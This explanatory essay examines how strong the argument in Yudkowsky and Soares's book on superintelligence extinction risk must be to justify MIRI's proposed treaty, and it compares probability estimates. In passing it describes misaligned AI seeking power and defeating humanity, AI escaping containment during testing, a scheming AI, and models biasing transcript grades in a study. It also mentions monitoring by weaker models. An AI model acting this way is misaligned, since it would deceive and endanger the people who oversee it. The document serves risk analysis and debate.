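# How Strong a Case for Extinction Risk Must Be Before It Justifies Drastic Action

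## The question and the dispute that raised it

Extinction risk is the probability that an event or a technology kills all humans. People who judge such a risk to be high often ask governments for drastic action, meaning a response that is very expensive, coercive or hard to reverse, such as a worldwide ban on a line of research. Whether governments should agree is partly a scientific question and partly a question about how to decide under uncertainty. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so governments must decide while some steps of the argument are untested. A ban would cause losses whether or not the danger was real.

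The best-known current case of this kind concerns superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, that superintelligence will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to the work leading to it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence years before today's AI companies existed, and Soares is its president. Opponents treat the book as the main argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, but granted that this book comes closer than anything else to "a canonical case for AI doom".

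### The thesis and the argument for it

The book's title leaves out a qualification. The full thesis is that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI, then everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for this, and they are not talking about today's chatbots. They also do not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. *The Problem*, a statement of the same position that MIRI published shortly before the book, says that ways to build superintelligence without the fatal defects probably exist in principle, as a long-term hope. Pointing to some future method that might work therefore does not refute the thesis.

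The authors do not number their premises, and reviewers carve the argument up in different ways, but it comes to about five steps.

1. If nobody intervenes, someone will build superintelligence. Nothing in physics reserves the highest intelligence for brains, some companies say openly that they are trying, and an AI that can do AI research could speed up the making of its successors. One of MIRI's examples of how quickly a machine can pass the human level is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the game to outclassing every human player.

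2. Developers grow these systems rather than design them. An optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's output scores well. No engineer can read off from the weights what the system will do in a new situation.

3. Training a system to succeed at long tasks gives it goals, and they will not be the goals its developers had in mind. "Goal" implies no feelings here: the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. For the mismatch the authors lean on evolution, which favoured reproduction and produced creatures that crave ice cream and use contraception. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend; a misaligned AI has other goals.

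4. A misaligned superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, and nobody would survive its victory. The authors compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army. The machine need not hate anyone. They expect at least one of its many goals to be open-ended, so that one more gram of matter or joule of energy always helps a little, and humans would be in the way or would depend on the same resources.

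5. There is no second attempt. In a passage that *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* quotes, the authors describe a gap between "before" and "after". Before it, the AI is too weak to kill everyone and developers can still correct it. After it, any failure is final, so a method that developers could test only on weak systems has to work on a strong one the first time.

The support for these steps is uneven. The claim that developers grow AI systems and cannot read the result describes current practice, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, accepts it even though he rejects the book's confidence. The claims about what goals an AI will end up with and who would win a conflict between AI and humans rest largely on analogies to evolution and cavalry. No experiment can safely confirm the claim that there is no second attempt, even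 if it is true, because every survivable test takes place before an AI is capable of killing everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares still call the conclusion an "easy call". In their introduction, they distinguish hard predictions from those that are easy despite great uncertainty about the details. Quirk quotes their two illustrations in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which numbers a person will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but one can safely predict that the ticket will lose. Nobody can track the molecules of an ice cube in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive and who will build it, but easy to predict what will happen to humanity afterwards.

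The illustrations are good, but they also show how much the argument still has to establish. A lottery has known odds, and the ice cube example rests on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable count of the goals that training might produce. The prediction is easy only for a reader who already accepts that nearly all of those goals are incompatible with human survival.

MIRI's wording also varies in strength. The book says everyone "will die". *The Problem* reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal says only that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", which could describe a probability of 60 percent.

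### What the authors ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to ban companies from continuing to develop AI as they have been. Signatories would enforce the ban mainly by controlling hardware. Training a powerful AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), so the signatories would gather these chips where observers from several powers can monitor how the owners use them.

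The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the book's proposals at length in his *Book Review*. The authors suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 unmonitored. They say they set the limit low because nobody can calculate how many GPUs would be fatal. Publishing research into more efficient AI techniques would also become illegal. If a country outside the treaty insisted on building a data centre to push AI further, the treaty's members would ask it to stop and offer it membership on equal terms. If it refused, they would destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even under a threat of nuclear retaliation. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the authors expect the regime to last for decades but not for ever.

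*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, puts these ideas into legal form. It doubles the limit to the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and creates an international agency to inspect anything larger. Under its definitions, anyone who trains an AI beyond the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. The document states that its authors are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

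MIRI's technical governance team published a longer version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes the United States and China as the first parties. According to MIRI, a cluster of 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The agreement measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10^22 operations would be monitored, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal, apart from specialised exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4 took more than 10^25, over ten times that limit, and by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models past 10^25. The agreement would therefore rule out new general-purpose models of GPT-4's size as well as the next generation. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.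 The signatories could impose sanctions on states or groups that tried to build superintelligence anyway, and could use targeted military force against them in emergencies or when other means had failed.

The authors believe that all this would change little in most people's daily lives. If they are right, the ban would burden people much less than it seems to, and a weaker case could justify it. They also see the ban as the hopeful part of their message. They say "the situation is not hopeless" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*), because the machine does not exist yet.

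### The "no buts" standard

A call for drastic action invites the demand that the case for it meet a "no buts" standard. Under this standard, no premise can be open to a live objection, meaning one that an informed person can still press.

Critics use the standard as a test the arguer must pass. Kraus judges the book's central thesis "unproven" and its case short of "a knockdown argument", because three questions about alignment, conflict and the period before superintelligence remain open. But he does not conclude that governments can relax, and says even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes people who apply a cruder version of the standard and refuse to consider a catastrophe until someone has proved every statement mathematically. He observes that the same people worry about biased AI systems without any mathematical model of bias.

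An arguer can also claim to have met the standard already, and Yudkowsky and Soares come close to doing so. Their book's title omits "probably", which Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, would insert before "dies". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes a case in which each chapter narrows the possibilities "until only catastrophe seems to remain". Arguing this way is risky because a single plausible objection refutes the claim that there are none. Readers who notice one may dismiss the danger along with the overstatement, even though the objection may reduce the danger only slightly.

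The lottery ticket example is a useful check on both sides. The prediction that a ticket will lose is excellent, even though the objection that it might win is true. Judging how much such an objection matters requires probabilities.

### Credence, conditional probability and two kinds of disaster

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 thinks rain has a one in five chance, and would consider odds of four to one against it fair. Credences let a reader give an objection partial weight. For example, a reader who finds the evolution analogy weak can lower a credence from 0.95 to 0.7 instead of accepting or rejecting the argument outright.

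A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that a healthy swimmer drowns this year is minute; given that a strong current has carried the swimmer out to sea, it is not. The thesis of the book is a claim about a conditional probability, that of everyone dying given that someone builds superintelligence with something like current techniques. The overall risk from that source also depends on whether anyone does build it:

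P(built and everyone dies) = P(built) × P(everyone dies, given built)

Suppose a person puts the conditional probability at 0.95 and the chance that anyone builds such a machine within twenty years at 0.4. The risk over those twenty years is then 0.38. This person agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about almost everything but still expects humanity to survive the period.

MIRI's figure of 90 percent is conditional on a different assumption, that governments do not respond aggressively. Deciding whether to impose a ban requires both that kind of estimate and the probability of extinction under a ban, which is not zero because a state might cheat or the treaty might collapse.

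Existential risk includes both extinction and the permanent loss of human control or potential. If an AI took power permanently and kept a million people alive in comfort, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination and inclined towards it, but more controversy about whether everyone would die. The outlook could therefore be terrible even if the book's title is false. Two people who quote a "risk from AI" may also be giving probabilities of different events, so a reader has to find out which events they mean before comparing the figures.

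### What a judge of the case has to settle

A legislator voting on MIRI's treaty would first have to decide whether to judge the claim that everyone dies, the argument for it or the ban, since any one of these can be sound when another is not. How do credences in the separate steps combine into a single probability, and how far should that probability move because the argument may contain an unnoticed mistake? Is the result high enough to justify the treaty's inspections and airstrikes, or only something milder? What should the legislator do if the probability is mostly guesswork, or so tiny that only the size of the disaster makes it matter? If neither side can prove its case, should the decision go against those who want to build or those who want to forbid building? Should governments act now or wait for better evidence, given that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the situation will get much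 clearer before it is too late? And if a case for drastic action can succeed despite some reservations, what must it still show?

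## Separating the claim, the argument and the proposed action

A legislator who wants to judge MIRI's case should first write down exactly what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Their reviewers have often disagreed because they were judging different claims.

### Three propositions

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, complains that critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) conflate three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that its policy is right. He had seen critics find fault with the arguments and then treat the title and the policy as refuted too.

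A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who expects a bridge to collapse because the mayor opened it on a Friday has given no reason to fear the bridge, but its cables may still be rusting. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, notes that if people used a superintelligence to make a biological weapon that killed everyone, the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be true, but not for the reason the book argues, which is that the AI would have alien goals. He admits that defending the title this way is close to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to an easier one under attack. He thinks it is fair anyway, because that danger would also be a reason for the book's proposed ban.

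Kendiukhov goes further and thinks the claim in the title would hold even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong. He argues that safe superintelligence requires people to solve many hard, independent problems at once, under time pressure. This reasoning works for arguments that describe alternative routes to disaster, since refuting one leaves the others intact. But the steps of the book's main argument depend on each other. If a superintelligence never acquired goals of its own, it would not matter whether a misaligned one could beat humanity. Refuting that step would therefore damage the case far more than refuting one of twenty independent arguments. A weak case from people who have spent years on a conclusion is also some evidence against it, though only a little here, because Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book short and wrote it for beginners.

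A reader can also reject the claim in the book's title and still accept the policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* opens with the question of what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent, so MIRI's own treaty team does not base its case for a ban on near-certainty. Harms replies at length to a review of the book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog calls that figure insane for a danger of this size and wants the world to do much more about it. But he would put the effort into alignment research, and he thinks the book leaves readers believing that everything except a ban is futile.

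Kendiukhov thinks that a non-negligible probability of extinction and astronomical stakes are enough to justify extraordinary precautions, but we also need reason to think the precautions would reduce the risk. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. The degree of certainty is irrelevant, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. He is arguing against violence towards AI companies, which would not stop AI, but the same reasoning applies to any proposed action, including the treaty he supports. Someone could be certain that the title is true and still need a separate reason to think the treaty would reduce the danger.

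Yudkowsky accepts that burden. He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, since shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity and would only delay extinction slightly. This weakens Kendiukhov's reply to people who call a shutdown unrealistic, which is that feasibility and desirability are different questions. They are for most policies, but if a ban does little good unless nearly every capable country joins, whether it is worth attempting depends largely on how likely those countries are to join.

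Kendiukhov's list also lacks a premise that Harms identifies, that humanity may well build superintelligence with something like modern methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call the claim in their title an "easy call", but Harms stresses that they do not say the same about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon.

### From the qualified claim to the title

The book's full thesis covers superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and present understanding. *The title is reasonable*, an essay defending the book, defines "it" as an AI smart enough to defeat all of humanity. It defines "current techniques" as methods of growing an AI so opaque that developers cannot make a decently confident guess at how powerful the next training run will be, or how the resulting AI will handle unusual cases. The essay concedes that the book is slightly unclear on this point.

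On that reading, the thesis does not apply if researchers learn to predict AI systems' behavior from their weights, so someone who expects this does not contradict the thesis.

But each objection that the qualification answers also describes a way for humanity to escape the disaster. A thesis about today's methods doesn't establish what will happen if a company builds superintelligence in 2045 with much better ones. For this reason, some AI safety researchers accept something close to the qualified thesis but still reject the title. They note that getting from the thesis to the title requires an extra premise, and that there are two candidates for it.

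One possible premise is that superintelligence will arrive in a world very like the present one, because it comes very soon or because earlier AI systems have little effect. The argument would then be that building superintelligence in today's world would kill everyone, and whoever builds it will do so in a world like today's, so everyone dies if anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot rely on this premise, because they decline to say when superintelligence will come.

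The authors' argument depends on the other candidate premise, that the outcome will be the same even if the world changes a great deal before superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence might be decades away, strong but survivable AI might be in use for years beforehand, and researchers might by then have much more practice at noticing and correcting what their systems do wrong.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their claim holds for ever. In a reply on the book's website, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely, rather than to shut it all down?*, they say they are fully on board with humanity building smarter-than-human AI eventually, but would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. So their position must be that nothing likely to happen on the present course will help enough, and the book spends little time on this. Kraus found more in the online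 supplement, where they assert that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". They also fall back on the gap between "before" and "after", and Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break. Part of that disagreement is about how suddenly AI will pass the human level.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the premise matters. Suppose a reader gives the qualified thesis a probability of 0.9. The reader also thinks there is a 0.5 chance that methods and understanding will change substantially before anyone builds superintelligence, and that the chance of everyone dying would then be 0.3. The overall chance that everyone dies if anyone builds it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This reader is nearly as pessimistic as the authors about today's techniques, but would add "probably" to the title, as Mowshowitz would.

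The same premise affects the policy. If the years before superintelligence offer chances to reduce the danger, incremental safety work is worth more and becomes a serious alternative to a ban. But those chances are worth little if companies move too fast to use them, and a ban would allow time for the changes the optimists are counting on.

### A claim and the confidence behind it

Bentham's Bulldog also criticises Yudkowsky and Soares as overconfident and says they have not shown that extreme pessimism is warranted. Harms replies that this misreads their thesis. He says they assert that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that the reader should be more than 90 percent sure of it. He attributes their own pessimism to years of looking for solutions and failing to find them, an experience that no short introductory book could convey. Harms thinks a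 lay reader who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a wild and disputed subject should make anyone so confident.

The distinction is sound but limited. "The bridge will collapse" is a claim about a bridge, while "you should be 90 percent sure that the bridge will collapse" is a claim about evidence. A reader can find the book's evidence thin and still have no positive reason to think its thesis is false. Harms is right to object when a critic argues "they have not proved it, so it is not true."

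But the distinction does not answer the charge of overconfidence. Listeners ordinarily take a flat assertion to mean that the speaker is sure. The authors reinforce that impression with their comparison to an ice cube melting in hot water. Quirk, who likes the passage, reads it as implying confidence on the level of a natural law. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls the death of everyone overwhelmingly more likely than survival. The authors also say that people's loved ones will die "with very high probability" unless governments intervene. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Harms says that Yudkowsky objects to giving such figures and distrusts his own, but guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of existential catastrophe if anyone builds a strong superintelligence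 without a breakthrough in alignment. The authors do make claims about how likely the disaster is, and readers may ask what supports them.

If the book's confidence rests on experience it does not describe, a reader has to treat that confidence as testimony. *The title is reasonable* quotes some of that experience from the online supplement. MIRI ran workshops on how to build an AI that lets people correct it, with mathematicians who included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. The essay argues that the book should at least have mentioned this. The workshops are real evidence that the problem is hard, but weak evidence that a large and well-paid field will fail to solve it. MIRI itself remarks that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

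On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the blunt title by saying that they do not intend it to convey complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who has lifted a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend. Nobody would object to the missing "probably", but the friend loses nothing by putting the vial down, so it makes no difference whether the poison kills 60 percent of the people who drink it or 99 percent. A worldwide ban on a line of research requires major sacrifices, so that difference might decide whether the ban is justified.

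### The premises underneath

In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for at length and two more that they need but barely defend. The three explicit premises are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail.

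She readily accepts the claim about power. She compares people who plan to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds who plan to trap a parent in a room and eat ice cream unsupervised. The children do not know enough to see why the plan will fail. She was uncertain before reading the book about what an AI would want, and she still is. Companies plainly cannot make chatbots behave as intended in every conversation, but a chatbot asked what two plus two is answers four every time, so training does make some behaviour reliable. She agrees that today's safety methods are not enough, but not that every line of research is hopeless.

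The argument has two implicit premises. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this premise, because many people picture a much better ChatGPT rather than a machine with goals of its own. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, so any measure worth taking should be taken now.

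Kraus's three open questions partly overlap with the points above. The first is how hard alignment is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small mistakes have severe consequences. Kraus answers that other comparisons suggest it is easier. Unlike evolution, AI companies have engineers who can pause the process, examine the results and change the conditions. He also thinks near-future AI might help with alignment research while still being safe to use. In December 2025 he added that the precursors of superintelligence had so far been mostly harmless chat assistants. That point is weaker now, because by April 2026 Yudkowsky was listing escapes from containment during testing among the things that AI systems already do.

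Kraus next asks whether a misaligned AI would win. Intelligence is not the same as power, and an AI might need slow laboratory work before it had a decisive weapon. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder it, as would cheaper AI models that read its messages for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side. He also asks what will happen before superintelligence exists. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI named Sable can settle one of the greatest open problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds such a world implausible.

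The table below lists the main premises. People can settle a conceptual premise by working out what their words and assumptions imply, while an empirical premise depends on facts about the world.

| Premise | Kind | What would test it | Does the ban depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build superintelligence unless governments stop it | Empirical | Progress on long tasks, and on AI research done by AI | Yes, though a fair chance is enough |
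| Nobody can build superintelligence without giving it long-term goals | Both | Whether strong models pursue ends that nobody gave them | Partly; companies may build the goal-seeking kind anyway |
| Its goals will be incompatible with human survival or control | Empirical | Whether trained behaviour lasts as models get stronger and meet new situations | Yes |
| A misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity | Both | Security exercises; evidence on how much slow laboratory work a decisive weapon needs | Yes |
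| It would kill everyone and not merely rule them | Empirical | No safe test exists | No |
| Safety methods that work on weaker AI will fail on superintelligence | Empirical | Partial tests, each time a stronger model replaces a weaker one | Largely; if the methods carry over, gradual safety work may be enough |
| Nothing that happens before superintelligence will change the outcome | Empirical | How companies and governments respond to accidents | Yes, for a ban that starts now |
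| A ban would reduce the risk by more than milder measures would | Empirical | Trials of chip monitoring; the record of comparable treaties | Entirely, even if every other premise is true |

The premise that a superintelligence could defeat humanity shows why it helps to mark which part of an argument is conceptual. *The title is reasonable* defines superintelligence as an AI that can outmanoeuvre all of humanity, which makes the premise true by definition. Kraus's doubts about laboratories and rival AIs then become doubts about whether and when anyone will build such a machine. A debater who uses this definition to argue that superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a weaker one (better than people at most mental tasks) to argue that it is coming, has not shown that the machine they expect could defeat humanity.

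Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can test claims of this sort, but this is truer of some premises than others. Nobody can safely check whether a superintelligence would spare a few people, but anyone with access to current models can look for goals that their developers did not intend. The main complaint in the *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes was that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added an example of such a test, a result from the AI company Anthropic that counted against this complaint. Anthropic had told models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when warned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 percent of the time when warned that a positive grade would. They seem to have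 cared about something other than grading correctly. This is much less than a lasting ambition of the kind the book describes, but it should move a reader who had thought that such systems want nothing at all.

### What an objection does to the case

The claim would be empty if physics or engineering ruled out superintelligence, and false if an alignment method demonstrably worked on systems of any strength. In either case, the ban would lose most of its point. Nobody has established either, and a critic who only raises the possibility has at most made the claim less probable.

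Most of the objections still under debate show that a good outcome is possible, not that it will happen. This is true of the real differences between evolution and AI training, and of the hope that AI will help with alignment research. A reader who finds both objections fairly strong has good grounds for calling Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, but may still believe that everyone will probably die if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

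Other objections can be entirely correct without weakening the case for action. Someone may argue that an AI with even a slight concern for people would keep some of them alive, since doing so would take so few of its resources. If so, "everyone dies" is false. But few voters would stop supporting a ban if they learned that the likely result was a small, permanently captive human population. *The title is reasonable* argues by analogy that a 1950s book claiming nuclear war would kill everyone would have been wrong, since nuclear war probably would not cause extinction, but that the correction would hardly have changed what readers ought to do.

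The essay also lists arguments against the policy that don't dispute the claim in the title. One is that cruder AI and human misuse may soon be about as dangerous as superintelligence, while coordination is easier now, with few developers. On this view, continuing with AI-assisted alignment is a better gamble than a pause. Another is that somewhat stronger models could teach researchers a great deal about alignment, which counts against stopping now but not against stopping later. The essay's author is not persuaded by the second argument, because a worldwide moratorium would take years to negotiate and campaigners may as well begin now.

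Piper's position shows that someone can support a drastic policy without accepting the whole argument for extinction risk. She doubts that current projects will produce a general superintelligence, and she is not persuaded that alignment is hopeless or that there is no time to wait. She still concludes that no company should be allowed to try to build one. She writes in The Argument that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, people would not spend long discussing whether the company was exaggerating its progress.

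## Combining the probabilities of the premises

A legislator who has assigned a credence to each premise of MIRI's case still needs one probability for the conclusion. Safety engineers have a standard method for this kind of problem, the event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a tree that starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Each path is one way the accident could unfold, and the engineer calculates its probability by multiplying the probabilities along it.

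### What near-certainty demands

The rule behind the multiplication is called the chain rule. For three premises A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier premises are true. The rule is a theorem, and it holds whether or not the premises affect each other.

Under this rule, five equally likely premises make a conclusion 95 percent likely only if each is about 99 percent likely given the earlier ones, since 0.99^5 is about 0.951. If each is 95 percent likely, the conclusion drops to 77 percent. At 90 percent each it is 59 percent, and at 80 percent each it is 33 percent. A conclusion that needs every premise also can't be more probable than its least likely premise, so a reader who gives one premise 70 percent can't give the conclusion more than 70 percent, however sure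 they are of the others.

Suppose we grant the first of the five or so steps in MIRI's argument, that someone will build superintelligence. The other four steps would then each need a probability of about 99.75 percent, or a 1 in 400 chance of being false, to reach the 99 percent that Harms attributes to Yudkowsky.

This is a demanding requirement, but long chains sometimes meet it. A postal service has to collect a letter, sort it, carry it to another town, sort it again and deliver it, and nearly all letters arrive. The number of steps someone can name matters less than how reliably each follows from the last. A step that is true by definition has a conditional probability of 1, so it does not lower the combined probability. The premise about defeating humanity is such a step on some definitions of superintelligence.

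### Two worked estimates

Bentham's Bulldog got his 2.6 percent by listing five ways humanity might escape a misaligned AI. Harms restated them in a form that Bentham's Bulldog accepted as accurate. Each probability is conditional on the earlier escapes having failed.

1. Nobody ever builds AIs that could plausibly seize power: 10 percent.
2. Ordinary training makes the large majority of them safe: 70 percent. The training he has in mind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.
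3. Researchers invent other methods in time, and developers use them: 70 percent.
4. People catch the AIs doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them worldwide: 60 percent.
5. Even a superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20 percent.

Disaster requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. "Disaster" here includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, so this is an estimate of existential risk.

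It's tempting to set this figure beside MIRI's "upward of 90%", but MIRI's leaves out an aggressive response by governments, while Bentham's Bulldog counts one among the escapes. Harms found that he had allowed for a global ban in the first item as well. Someone deciding whether to impose a ban needs to know the risk without one. If we strike out the fourth escape, the product becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.065. The risk on his own numbers is then 6.5 percent, two and a half times the figure he is known for. (Whether 2.6 or 6.5 percent would be enough to justify a ban depends on what the ban costs.)

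The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this type in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He split the question of whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
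| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

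None of these probabilities seems extreme, and modest changes to several of them can change the product substantially. For example, raising the third, fourth and fifth premises to 50, 80 and 50 percent nearly doubles the product, to 9.9 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith announced that his own estimate had risen above 10 percent.

His reviewers assigned their own probabilities to the premises, and their results ranged much more widely. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney arrived at 0.00002 percent and 3.5 percent, respectively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, arrived at 65 percent, and Soares at more than 77 percent. Thorstad's and Soares's results differ by a factor of nearly four million. They would differ by about that much if Thorstad had given each premise about 8 percent and Soares about 96 percent.

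Agreeing on a list of premises therefore did little to bring these people to the same answer. It does let them find the premise on which they differ most, which they could not do by comparing only their final probabilities. A legislator should not put much weight on Carlsmith's 5 percent by itself, since competent people used his framework and reached widely different answers.

### The multiple stage fallacy

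Yudkowsky distrusts this whole procedure and coined the name "multiple stage fallacy" for the habit of listing stages that must all occur before some outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. A person can make almost any event look unlikely this way, including events that have happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, traces the error to three sources.

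The first error is failing to update on the earlier stages. The chain rule calls for conditional probabilities, but even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if a surprising stage had succeeded. People also overlook alternative routes. If an outcome can come about without one of the listed stages, that stage does not belong in the product. Finally, people tend to choose middling probabilities because they are reluctant to say "98 percent" about anything uncertain. A motivated sceptic can always think of another stage, and a long enough list of such probabilities will push the product towards zero.

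Arbital's example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver said that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, and Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes Silver's later admission: "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake."

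Trump's win is weak evidence against the forecast, since events with a probability of 2 percent do happen. Stronger evidence comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's estimates gave him a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 75 percent. Silver had apparently imagined the Trump of August 2015 struggling to collect delegates, but a Trump who had already won a string of primaries was a much stronger candidate. The forecast also shows the second mistake, because Trump collected so many delegates that there was no convention fight, and the "endgame" stage never took place.

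Correcting only the last two stages would have raised the forecast from about 1.6 percent to 4.7 percent (0.0625 × 0.75). That is about three times as high but still low, and Arbital acknowledges that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015.

Yudkowsky concludes that staged estimates are "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use them. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes a milder claim, that the approach gives answers that are systematically too low, and its author is 75 percent confident that the essay's claims are largely correct. The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends staged estimates in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman denies that he was a motivated sceptic. He says he wanted cryonics to work, set the probability at which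 he would sign up before he built the model, and would have signed up if the estimate had reached it. He thinks that people estimating something large and uncertain have few alternatives, and that writing out the steps guards against the common tendency to overlook what can go wrong with a plan.

Kaufman has the stronger argument about method. Two examples cannot show that staged estimates are generally too low. Refusing to multiply the probabilities also risks the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts because the details make it vivid. The story of Sable, the AI that takes over the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, could easily have this effect on readers. Yudkowsky's three sources of error are most useful as a checklist for a particular estimate.

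### Applying the checklist to the 2.6 percent

Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog commits all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and had already said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Even if there are no warning shots (visible, survivable accidents) and people build misaligned agents, he does not think everyone is close to certain to die. He contrasted this with Silver's case, where a Trump who had passed the first three stages would very probably pass the rest. He also pointed out that people err in the other direction by forgetting to multiply.

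Harms has caught a real mistake in how Bentham's Bulldog updates his probabilities. The third escape matters only if ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe. Yet one of his reasons for optimism at that stage is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, the method that has just failed. He also lists ways of catching a scheming AI, such as reading its written reasoning or building a lie detector. Harms asks what developers would do after catching it. They could train it more, but that has not worked so far. They could get frightened and shut it down, but that is the fourth escape, which already has its own probability of 60 percent. Harms suggests merging the second and third escapes into one with a probability of 91 percent, which gives the same total and shows more clearly how optimistic the two estimates are together.

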